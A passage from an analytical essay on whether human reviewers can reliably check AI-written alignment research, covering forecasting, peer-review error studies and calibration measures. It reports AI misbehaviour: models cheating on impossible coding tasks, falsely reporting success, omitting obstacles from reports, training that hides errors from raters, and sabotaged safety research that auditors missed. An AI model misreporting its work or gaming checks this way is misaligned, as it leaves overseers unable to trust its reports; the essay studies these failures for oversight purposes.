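They also report that all the models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2. A forecaster who can foresee only part of an outcome should predict less extreme changes than actually occur, so this alone doesn't make its forecasts miscalibrated. Someone deciding whether to act on a forecast needs to know how large the real change tends to be for a given prediction. The published figures imply that it averages about 80% of the predicted size (0.49 divided by the fitted slope of 0.61), so by that measure the forecasts were slightly too large.

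### Choosing experiments and reading the results

Researchers also have to decide what to try next and what to conclude from the result. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested these skills on eight research tasks. They recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and gave people and models the same 40 hours of computing time. The same AI system wrote the code for everyone, so differences in programming skill mattered less. A model got a "compute multiplier" of 2 if it reached a given score in half the computing time that the best expert attempt needed. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

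The tasks gave quick, clear feedback, since scoring added little noise and typically took less than ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn then made four of the tasks harder by hiding the scoring method and the data that researchers normally use to check their progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. No experts attempted the harder versions, so it is also unclear whether the lack of a score reduces models' performance more than people's.

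The experts seemed better at telling a real gain from noise. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied from run to run, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. These observations come from reading transcripts, so they are weaker evidence than the scores. Still, a reviewer needs the habit of checking gains against noise when an agent presents the best of 150 attempts. People can learn this habit from experience, because repeating an experiment soon shows whether the gain was real.

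Some alignment experiments turn up behavior that few people would have thought to look for. In 2025 Betley, Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not mention them. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice, praised Nazis or said that AI should enslave humans in response to unrelated questions. The team named this emergent misalignment.

Before publishing their work on emergent misalignment, Owain Evans and his colleagues showed researchers who did not know the results a long list of possible outcomes, including the real ones, and asked them to rate how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real outcomes highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans, according to a post by Evans that thezvi quotes in *On Emergent Misalignment*. Evans called the exercise "a little survey" in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain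 Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, describes the failure to expect it as "an alarming gap in our understanding of model alignment".

This one result can't show how well researchers predict in general, especially since it became well known partly because it was surprising. But the reaction to it shows how easily people can fail to learn from feedback. After the paper came out, a number of people on Twitter said they had expected the result. Anyone who sincerely but wrongly remembers expecting a result learns nothing from it. Evans could reply with the survey because his team had collected opinions before anyone knew the answer.

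Carlsmith lists this experiment as an example of normal science. Researchers did not foresee the effect, but they could investigate it once they had seen it. The effect disappeared when the team trained the model on secure code, and mostly disappeared when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Carlsmith's claim that people are fairly good at judging scientific work is about judging results after they come in, so poor predictions don't refute it. But they do make it harder for reviewers to catch bugs. People often find a bug because a result looks wrong to them, and that requires a decent idea of what a right result would look like.

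### Conceptual argument

Researchers have to answer some alignment questions before anyone can test the answers, such as which dangers to prepare for and whether a proposed way of supervising very capable AI would work once such AI exists. A reader can notice whether the argument for an answer is clear and consistent and how well it survives objections, and these cues have some value. Carlsmith points out that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well about what counts as good work or a forceful objection, even while they disagree about the big questions. A reviewer can probably learn to recognize a well-made argument in the same way.

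The reviewer doesn't learn whether the conclusions of well-made arguments tend to be true. Colleagues' quick approval can easily be mistaken for confirmation, but they judge the argument by the same cues as the reviewer, so a field can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Carlsmith considers humanity's record in conceptual research "pretty weak" compared with its record in science, and cites persistent disagreement in conceptual fields as a reason to be wary of human evaluation in them.

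Researchers can sometimes test theoretical arguments about alignment eventually. As AI systems improved, they became able to run experiments on deceptive behavior and oversight methods that had been purely theoretical. Anyone who had written down a definite prediction could then have scored it. But the feedback came years later and covered only a few of the arguments, which is too little to train an intuition.

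How much this matters depends on how much conceptual work researchers need. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they won't need major, untestable conceptual advances to build an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. He thinks they mainly need many more experiments of the kind they already run. But he accepts that a safety case for such a system is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different sorts of evidence into an estimate of risk.

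Bowkis and colleagues point out that such judgments come up even when researchers break the problem into smaller parts. Someone still has to decide how much an experiment on one specially trained model bears on whether the next AI system is scheming. If that person gets it wrong, every safety assessment that relies on the experiment could be wrong.

### Whether alignment can learn from its mistakes

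Carlsmith attributes the sciences' good record to experiments and formal methods, and notes that fields struggle when these are harder to use. For instance, neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

Bowkis and colleagues agree that science has progressed but give much less credit to scientists' judgment. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 work. On this account, physics succeeded because later experiments kept exposing bad judgments. This correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment, it might come only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

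Carlsmith recognizes this problem, writing that researchers can try again after a failed training run but might not get another chance after a critical flaw in a safety case. The remaining disagreement is largely about how many alignment errors are unrecoverable.

Most errors in individual experiments can probably be corrected safely. If a paper wrongly reports that a probe detects lies in a small model, another team can repeat the work the next week without putting anyone at risk. Reviewers can learn from mistakes like that, and here Carlsmith's comparison with other sciences seems right. The comparison is much weaker for the step from systems that people have tested to a more capable one that they can't safely test. Carlsmith suggests practicing that step on problems whose answers can be checked. Researchers could train a model on easy problems, see how it does on harder ones they can still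 check, and use the pattern to estimate how it will do on problems they can't. This would give them real feedback on predicting how models generalize, but it would not tell them whether the pattern continues for the problems they can't check, which are the ones they need to make predictions about.

A developer's own release history can't teach its researchers good judgment either. Bowkis and colleagues note that people can reliably test alignment methods only on systems weaker than humans, which pose little risk and often misbehave in obvious ways. Reviewers who judge ten such systems safe and see no disaster may wrongly feel vindicated, because systems too weak to cause a disaster wouldn't have caused one however badly the reviewers had judged them.

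## How AI authorship changes the errors a reviewer sees

Reviewers developed whatever skill they have mostly on research that people wrote. By Hogarth's definition, that experience prepares them for AI-written research only if the same cues and the same kinds of mistake appear in both. AI authorship changes the cues and the mistakes. Features that used to be a sign of care now take almost no effort to produce, and the errors that remain may be ones that people are bad at noticing.

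### When a cue becomes cheap

Reviewers don't have time to check every line, so they also rely on easy-to-see features such as clear prose, full references and an appendix of extra tests. These features are useful, though they don't make a result true, because they used to take time and understanding to produce. Authors who put that much into the writing had usually been careful with the research too.

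Suppose that 80% of papers are sound, and that 80% of the sound papers and 20% of the flawed ones are polished. A polished paper then has a 94% chance of being sound and an unpolished one has a 50% chance, so a busy reviewer can sensibly spend more time on the unpolished ones. If every author then gets a tool that makes 95% of papers polished, whether sound or flawed, a polished paper's chance of being sound drops to 80%, the same as for papers overall. A reviewer who still trusts polish as much as before is overconfident in polished papers by 14 percentage points, and can no longer use polish to tell sound papers from flawed ones.

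A cue such as polish can even come to indicate lower quality if weak papers get more of it than strong ones. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) found signs of this in 2.1 million preprints from three large archives, dated January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI assistance, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the words that people and the model tended to use. They then looked for the model's vocabulary in later abstracts.

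The researchers measured writing complexity by sentence length and syllables per word. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether each preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI assistance, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal when they counted promotional language instead, and again in 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine learning conference, where they used referees' scores to measure quality.

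Authors who started using AI also posted more papers, from 36% more in one archive to 60% more in another, so reviewers had more to read just as the cue weakened.

The study measures quality by other reviewers' verdicts, and those reviewers rated the complex AI-assisted papers lower. They evidently had some other way of judging the papers, so the result doesn't show that elaborate prose fooled anyone. Some referees may also have marked papers down for sounding like ChatGPT, which would produce the reversal even if the science was just as good. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation, and they note that their method misses heavily edited AI text. Their data also predate reasoning models. A reviewer whose agents write every report is probably closer to the invented example, in which nearly everything looks polished and polish doesn't help the reviewer judge quality.

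### Training for approval

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI errors may be harder to find than human ones. One is that developers train language models to produce the kind of answers people rate highly. Raters give an answer a low rating if they notice an error, but a flawed answer whose error they miss does as well as a correct one, or better if it is neater. Training is therefore more likely to remove errors that are easier to see. The errors that remain can be mostly those that reviewers miss, even if the model has no intent to deceive.

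In a hypothetical example, a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed. She catches 80% of the plain errors and 20% of the subtle ones. The developer then trains the model to win approval, and she reviews another 1,000 outputs, catching each kind of error at the same rate as before.

| | Errors | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: plain | 70 | 56 | 14 |
| Before: subtle | 30 | 6 | 24 |
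| **Before: all** | **100** | **62** | **38** |
| After: plain | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| After: subtle | 45 | 9 | 36 |
| **After: all** | **50** | **13** | **37** |

The model now makes half as many errors, but 37 still get past the reviewer, compared with 38 before, so the work she accepts is hardly any safer to build on. She may reasonably conclude that the model has become much more reliable, because the number of errors she catches has fallen by about four fifths, from 62 to 13. She is exactly as good as before at spotting each kind of error, but she now catches 26% of them overall, down from 62%. If she assumes that she still catches 62%, she will estimate that only 8 got past her.

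The result depends on training turning some plain errors into subtle ones. Of the 65 plain errors that disappeared, the model corrected 50 and made 15 harder to see. If it had corrected all 65, only 25 errors would have escaped review, a third fewer than before. So approval training can make accepted work safer or leave it about the same, and the reviewer sees a large fall in errors either way.

The mix of errors the reviewer catches is one clue to how many she misses. Subtle errors made up 10% of those she caught before the training and 69% afterward. If she recorded the kinds of error she found, and somebody had measured what share of each kind she misses, she could estimate how many errors were getting past her.

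### Why accepted errors teach nothing

Most reviewers will not get that far, because people often see the results of only some of their decisions, as Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth explain in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978). An employer learns how the applicants she hired turned out, but not how the rejected ones would have done. If most applicants would have been good at the job, most of her hires do well, and she becomes confident that she can pick good applicants even if she can't.

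This selective feedback is worse for a reviewer of alignment research than for the employer, who at least sees how the people she hired perform. The reviewer can usually confirm an error she catches by fixing the code and seeing the result change. But flawed work that she accepts looks just like the sound work. If she accepts a wrong conclusion about how a model will behave, she may not find out until somebody repeats the experiment or the model misbehaves.

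In the example, her only feedback after the training is her 13 correct catches. She gets no feedback on the 37 errors she accepted, and she could easily mistake that for evidence that they don't exist.

### Evidence on whether training hides errors

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tried to test the effect of approval training directly, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's ratings. They gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and its solutions to programming problems. After the training, the model was better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs.

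The study used models that are small by today's standards. In 2025, other researchers reported in a LessWrong post that bugs in its code had made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and did not find the effect. The argument that training for approval hides errors is still plausible, but the best-known experiment behind it is weak evidence.

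More recent systems do sometimes present failure as success. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. Human approval may not be the cause, because developers also train models on automated tests that they can pass by cheating. The testers could easily recognize a false report because they knew that no honest solution existed, an advantage that a reviewer of ordinary research doesn't have.

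A recent fall in errors in mathematical preprints is as hard to interpret as the one in the example. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich describes a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol searched for counterexamples to the preprints' main theorems. It reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, but in only 1.5% of 137 from August and September 2026. By then, more than a quarter of new preprints acknowledged the use of AI.

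Gehrunger thinks the fall was probably due to authors starting to run their own AI checks and fix what they found. He adds that part of it may have occurred because models find it harder to spot errors in an argument that a model wrote. We can't tell from the count of errors found how much each explanation contributed. The later figure also amounts to just two papers, so the true rate could be a good deal higher.

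### Mistakes that people would not make

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI agents to make "alien mistakes", which don't resemble human ones. An agent building a test for scheming might save it as "scheming_test.py", letting the model under test infer its purpose from the file name. The mistake is trivial to correct, but a human researcher probably wouldn't make it, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Models can also pick up much fainter clues, such as who wrote a text, so they could recognize a test from details that a person would never check.

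Mathematicians encountered many unfamiliar errors in 2026, when a group of them started First Proof, a series of tests of AI on research problems. In February they posted ten minor theorems they had proved but not published, and gave companies and the public a week to prove them. In the team's own trials, AI systems produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. The organizers had planned no formal grading and soon found that some of the submitted solutions were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", as The FAS Current's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* put it.

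The models would cite a published theorem as if it were stronger than it was, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the organizer Mohammed Abouzaid remarks that nobody who knew what all the words meant would make such mistakes. This helps explain why these mistakes are hard to catch. A teacher can usually assume that a student who uses advanced terms correctly has the basics right, and so skip over them, but that assumption can fail with a model.

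The second round, in June, was more tightly controlled. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems and brought in 30 specialists to grade the 39 solutions. At least two referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. The editors judged 5 solutions essentially flawless, 12 correct apart from minor revisions, and 3 in need of major repairs. They rejected the other 19.

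The referees repeatedly noticed that the solutions treated routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes with a claim that these followed from "standard arguments". A human author who proves small points thoroughly has usually taken at least as much trouble over the difficult one, but these solutions were often least detailed where the proof was most likely to fail. Careful treatment of the easy steps now takes little effort to produce, so it is another cue that reviewers can rely on less.

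False citations made some of the gaps harder to see. On a geometry problem by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was nearly the statement it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper of Guth's that contains no such result, and deduced the answer in a few lines. All three referees caught it. The same system claimed a complete proof for a problem about random processes, but it misquoted a result that the proof relied on. The actual result establishes a property "almost everywhere", while the proof needed it everywhere, and getting it everywhere was the whole difficulty of the problem. The editors thought a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate.

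Experts can take a long time to assess an error even after they notice it. One solution to a problem about matroids (structures that generalize the idea of independence) treated a key claim as a known fact and cited two references that did not prove it. The referees spent a lot of time trying to prove the claim themselves and concluded that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They then debated whether the solution deserved rejection or major revisions.

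These reports show what specialists can catch when they concentrate on short proofs in their own field. Nobody had a list of all the errors, so we can't tell what the specialists missed. Most reviewers of alignment research also work in worse conditions. A flawed proof contains the step that fails, so a patient reader can find it, but the equivalent gap in an experimental report may be a test that the agent never ran.

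Plain failures have become much rarer since June. First Proof (2026) reported that in the October round the best system, ProofCouncil, got nine of ten problems right and GPT-6 Astra on its own got seven, each two more than in June. But errors still get past good reviewers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an automated checking system, OSVerify, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed them all. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions survived revision.

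### Obstacles that go unreported

Some errors leave no trace in the text a reviewer reads. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

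Suppose an agent has to compare a lie-detecting probe's results on a model trained to deceive with its results on an ordinary model, but the file with the ordinary model's data is missing. The agent reports that the probe flagged 90% of the deceptive model's lies and leaves out the comparison. Every sentence in the report is true, but without the comparison, nobody knows whether the probe flags 90% of everything. A reviewer can notice the gap only by remembering what the report should have contained.

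OpenAI's results slightly resemble the example of the 1,000 outputs, because visible misconduct fell while a less visible fault became more common. But the tests measured different behaviors, and OpenAI does not attribute the omissions to training for approval in its announcement. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so a fairly simple remedy helps once someone knows about the fault.

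Models sometimes flag their own failures. Of the 22 solutions in First Proof's second round that needed major revisions or were rejected, at least five included a statement that they were incomplete, although one of these then continued as if the problem were solved. In October the organizers encouraged such admissions by giving wrong answers negative scores. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, a system from Anthropic, abstained on five of the ten problems. Three of its other five solutions were correct, no better a rate than GPT-6 Astra's seven out of ten. The samples are tiny, but while abstaining left the referees five fewer solutions to read, it evidently didn't make the others safe to accept unread.

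### Too much to read, and too hard to follow

Reviewers also have far more work to check. If the model in the earlier example produces 3,000 outputs instead of 1,000, and the reviewer checks each one as carefully as before, 111 errors get past her instead of 37. Bowkis and colleagues expect her to become less careful, because people with a lot to review feel pressure to read quickly.

Mathematics again gives an idea of how much reviewing is needed. *On mass-produced math* (2026) describes OpenAI's October release of results on 372 open problems. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, who wrote the paper, consider normal for research at this level. About 42% of the results had computer-checked proofs, leaving about 216 for people to read. In June, 30 First Proof referees had needed two days to grade 39 solutions of at most 12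 pages, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. At that rate, reading the 216 would take more than 300 days of work by specialists in the right fields. Lauren Williams, a First Proof organizer, called such grading "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

An error that reviewers miss can also affect later studies. For now, people mostly choose the metrics that agents optimize. Once agents devise their own, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, a hidden flaw in a metric will affect every later study that uses it. Papers by the same model may share errors for other reasons too, which makes it harder to combine their results into one estimate.

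The most speculative worry is that aligning a system far beyond human ability might require arguments that people can't follow at all. The arguments might use concepts that people don't have, or rules of thumb that a model learned from more data than anyone could read. A reviewer could then check the result only indirectly, and she couldn't find errors in the reasoning itself.

Nothing in the First Proof rounds went that far, but some correct proofs were already hard to read. One referee found a valid solution "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated. Another thought a second correct proof of the same theorem had lost its conceptual underpinnings. A reader who knows the idea behind a proof can anticipate what the next step should be and notice when it is wrong. Without the idea, the reader has to verify every step in isolation.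 Better systems still have this problem. In October, a third of ProofCouncil's answers got a negative average score for exposition, although nine of the ten were correct.

### People write for approval too, and AI work is easier to question

Human researchers also want to please reviewers. They choose the clearest graph, leave out the experiment that failed, and learn from rejections which weaknesses reviewers notice. The faults in published human research are therefore already the ones that got past reviewers, who have never had feedback on most of the errors they accepted.

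Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains such errors, but argue that AI research is optimized more strongly for approval. This is plausible, since a model's training may involve far more ratings than a researcher receives in a career. A researcher also has a reputation to lose if a colleague later finds that a result was wrong. But nobody seems to have measured how much these differences affect the errors in finished research, and the 2024 experiment is too weak to show how large the effect is.

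A reviewer can rerun and question AI work with little effort, which could offset some of these problems. An agent will repeat an experiment with a different random seed, explain any line of its code, or try to refute its own conclusion as often as the reviewer likes, whereas few people would ask a colleague to repeat a month's work because one number looked odd. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes asking two or three other models what is wrong with a promising AI argument, then reading it critically himself. He finds that their objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as settling the matter, partly because their errors are not independent.

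How much a reviewer can question depends on what she has access to. First Proof required every system in its second round to log its inputs, outputs and reasoning, and published the logs. OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results in its October release.

Rerunning an experiment can expose accidents, such as a lucky seed or a step that silently failed, but it is much less likely to expose a mistake in the design. If a model can infer from a file name that it is being tested, it will probably behave well in every repetition, and the reviewer will become more confident in a wrong result. To find the error, she needs to run a differently designed test. A laboratory that checks only suspicious results would miss the error because this result looks fine.

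## How well reviewers catch errors, and how to measure it

Reviewers seldom find out which errors they missed, so someone else has to know where the errors are to count the misses. In the 1990s, editors of medical journals began deliberately putting errors into a manuscript, sending it out for review and counting how many the reviewers reported.

### Planted errors in medical manuscripts

William Baxt and colleagues described one such experiment in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998). They invented a clinical trial in which a drug appeared to relieve migraine, put 10 major and 13 minor errors into the write-up, and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. About 200 replied. On average they found a third of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. The few who recommended accepting the paper found 17% of the major errors,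 compared with 39% for those who recommended rejecting it.

Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, was about to publish, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 potential reviewers, of whom 221 replied. The median reviewer found two of the weaknesses, according to the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts*. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none, as the BMJ's editor Smith (1997) wrote in *Peer review*. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference. One group didn't know that the paper was part of a study and did about as well as the others, so the low counts probably don't come from reviewers making less effort in an artificial test.

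*What errors do peer reviewers detect?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes the largest experiment, which also tested whether training helps. In it, 607 BMJ reviewers were sent three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. They found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They were best at noticing biased randomization (a flawed way of assigning patients to treatments). More than 60% of those who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't.

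After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-study package and a third got no training. According to an earlier report on the trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), the self-study group found an average of 3.14 major errors in the second paper, the workshop group 2.96 and the untrained group 2.13. On the third paper, about six months later, the groups no longer differed significantly once the researchers had adjusted for starting scores. About four in five people in each trained group had expected their reviews to improve.

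Cochrane's 2023 review of ten trials, *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, concluded that training may have little or no effect on review quality, but that most of the evidence warrants little confidence. Only one trial counted the errors reviewers caught, and its figures match those for the third BMJ paper, so the review doesn't independently confirm the BMJ result.

Experience alone doesn't seem to help either. Michael Callaham and Charles McCulloch analyzed 14 years of editors' ratings of every review at one emergency medicine journal. Most reviewers slowly got worse, according to a 2011 summary by EASE, the European Association of Science Editors. The ratings measure the overall quality of a review, which depends only partly on finding errors. But we would expect such a decline if reviewers seldom learn which errors they missed.

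### What the counts leave out

Error counts can make reviewers look worse than they are. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, unknowingly took part in one of the BMJ's tests. She recalled in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had listed three fatal flaws, said there were more, and offered to look closer, but the editors never asked her to. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking. On the second BMJ paper, untrained reviewers named barely two of the nine major errors, but 76% of them correctly recommended rejection.

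Putting nine errors in one paper can also make review look more reliable than it is. A reviewer who misses most of them may still find one, which is enough to reject the paper. If she had an independent 29% chance of catching each error, roughly the average for the first BMJ paper, she would miss all nine about 5% of the time, but she would miss a single fatal error 71% of the time. This calculation is rough because errors differ in difficulty. The single-error case is still the more relevant one, because a competent AI agent's report is more likely to contain one serious error than nine.

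Alignment researchers also work under different conditions from the BMJ reviewers, who were unpaid and worked from the text. A researcher in an AI laboratory can usually read the code, rerun the experiment and question the agent, but may also have far more to review. The medical results are good evidence that experts can read a paper and miss most of its serious errors, but we can't use them to estimate what share an alignment researcher would miss.

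### Tests on AI-written work

The most direct evidence comes from *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, November 2026). In this test, human auditors with AI assistance did little better than chance at telling sound safety research from research with deliberately inserted flaws.

Records of ordinary work are harder to interpret, because they include only the errors that somebody noticed. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments run by a team of AI agents and a human. A lead agent introduced about half of the recorded errors. The human caught 12% of the other agents' recorded errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. The human didn't necessarily overlook the rest, since an agent may have fixed many of them first. The agents tended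 to find problems in code and logs, while the human checked whether the outputs made physical sense. The figures omit any flaw that neither kind of check exposed.

Programmers have reviewed AI-written work for longer than most researchers have. Of 116 developers surveyed in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25% said they read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 99% said they had at least once accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Anyone who accepts enough code will eventually accept a bug, so the 99% figure is weak evidence of poor reviewing. More informatively, developers who read more carefully reported fewer such cases (a correlation of −0.53), although both measures are self-reports from memory.

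Developers say they are warier of AI-written code, but that may not make them better at judging it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in which 65% initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, and 61% required more evidence before approving them. It also describes an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a code revision. Labeling the revision as AI-written or human-written made no clear difference, but developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex.

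One company's records are more reassuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined what developers did after the company merged their changes. Changes labeled as AI-written were followed by a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than other changes. But they were also followed by a new feature 4.8 points more often, so the developers who made them seem simply to have been busier. The paper calls this result suggestive because it could not link a fix to the particular change that caused the bug. It would also miss bugs that nobody found within the two-week study window.

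### Measuring discrimination

None of the three medical experiments included a sound paper. A reviewer who rejected everything would have been right every time, so we can't tell from the results how well the reviewers distinguished sound papers from flawed ones. Measuring that requires both kinds of paper and two figures: the hit rate (the share of flawed papers a reviewer flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound papers she flags).

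Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, combines the two. Suppose that each paper makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Flawed papers make her more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and she flags every paper that exceeds a certain threshold. If her suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is

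d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A reviewer with 60% hits and 10% false alarms has a d′ of 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. If her d′ were zero, she would flag sound papers as often as flawed ones.

The reviewer can move her threshold without getting better or worse at telling flawed papers from sound ones. If she becomes more suspicious and flags 30% of the sound papers, she will catch 84% of the flawed ones. If she flags only 1% of the sound papers, she will catch 21% of the flawed ones. Her d′ is about 1.5 in all three cases.

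This makes the BMJ training result harder to interpret. On the second paper, 92% of the self-study group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. If the untrained group would have rejected 20% of sound papers and the self-study group 44%, both would have a d′ of about 1.5, and the training would only have made reviewers harsher. The trained reviewers named more of the planted errors, but reviewers who make more criticisms will tend to find more of the real errors.

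*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives both figures for people judging an AI system's answers. On questions where the model had been unsure, people who saw its suggestions adopted 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the incorrect ones. If rejecting a suggestion counts as flagging it, their hit rate was 39% and their false-alarm rate was 23%, for a d′ of about 0.5. The questions were unusually hard, and pooling many people makes this d′ only a rough value, but these people were far worse at telling errors from correct work than the reviewer in the example.

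### Measuring calibration

A reviewer can have a high d′ and still put the wrong number on her confidence. A common way to score stated probabilities is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the paper is sound and 0 if it is flawed. Lower scores are better. If 80% of papers are sound, a reviewer who always gives an 80% chance that a paper is sound scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. One who always gives a 90% chance scores 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17. The second reviewer overestimates the chance that a paper is sound by ten percentage points but scores only 0.01 worse.

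The Brier score also rewards discrimination. Recall the reviewer who sorted 100 papers into a pile of 80 that was 95% sound and a pile of 20 that was 20% sound, but gave them chances of 99% and 70%. Her score is 0.12, better than that of the perfectly calibrated reviewer who says 80% for everything. The score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − separation + p(1 − p)

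Calibration error is the average squared gap between the confidence she states for a pile and the share of it that is sound. Separation is the average squared gap between the share of each pile that is sound and the overall share, p. Both averages give larger piles more weight. For this reviewer, the formula gives 0.051 − 0.090 + 0.160 = 0.121. If she corrected her stated confidence to 95% and 20%, the first term would fall to zero and her score would fall to 0.07. A laboratory that looked only at her total score would miss this easy improvement.

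Checking calibration takes many cases. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident that each of 50 papers is sound, but the true rate for papers of that kind is 80%. The share of sound papers in the sample has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points, so the ten-point gap is only about 1.8 standard errors. About one time in 20, at least 45 of the 50 papers would be sound, and she would look well calibrated or even too cautious. The difference of 0.01 between the expected Brier scores for saying 90% and saying 80% is even harder to detect, at 0.9 standard errors. With 200 papers the ten-point gap is 3.5 standard errors, but a reviewer who uses several levels of confidence needs many cases at each one.

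### The same reviewer with fewer flawed papers

How far to trust a reviewer's flags depends on both her skill and the base rate, the share of papers that are flawed. The table shows what happens when the reviewer who flags 60% of flawed papers and 10% of sound ones reads 1,000 papers.

| Papers that are flawed | Flawed papers flagged | Sound papers flagged | Flags that are right | Accepted papers that are flawed |
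|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 180 | 70 | 72% | 16% |
| 10% | 60 | 90 | 40% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 6 | 99 | 5.7% | 0.4% |

A base rate near 30% is realistic for published machine learning papers, at least by one broad definition of a flaw. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) ran an AI checker on 2,500 of them and flagged a potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36%, depending on the conference or journal. These figures are rough because, when people examined 316 of the checker's flags of all kinds, 83% were real mistakes, and the checker found only 60% of the mistakes that the researchers had planted. By contrast, the AI check of mathematical preprints from August and September 2026 reported major errors in only 1.5%.

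As the base rate of flawed papers falls, the papers the reviewer accepts become much safer to build on, although she is no more skilled. But a larger share of her flags are false alarms. At a base rate of 1%, about 94% of the papers she flags are sound, and a colleague may spend a day checking each one.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is also misleading when flaws are rare. If 1% of papers are flawed, someone who accepts every paper without reading it is right 99% of the time, while the skilled reviewer is right about 90% of the time because she wrongly flags some sound papers. A laboratory that rewarded reviewers for accuracy would therefore encourage them to accept papers unread.

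### People miss more when targets are rare

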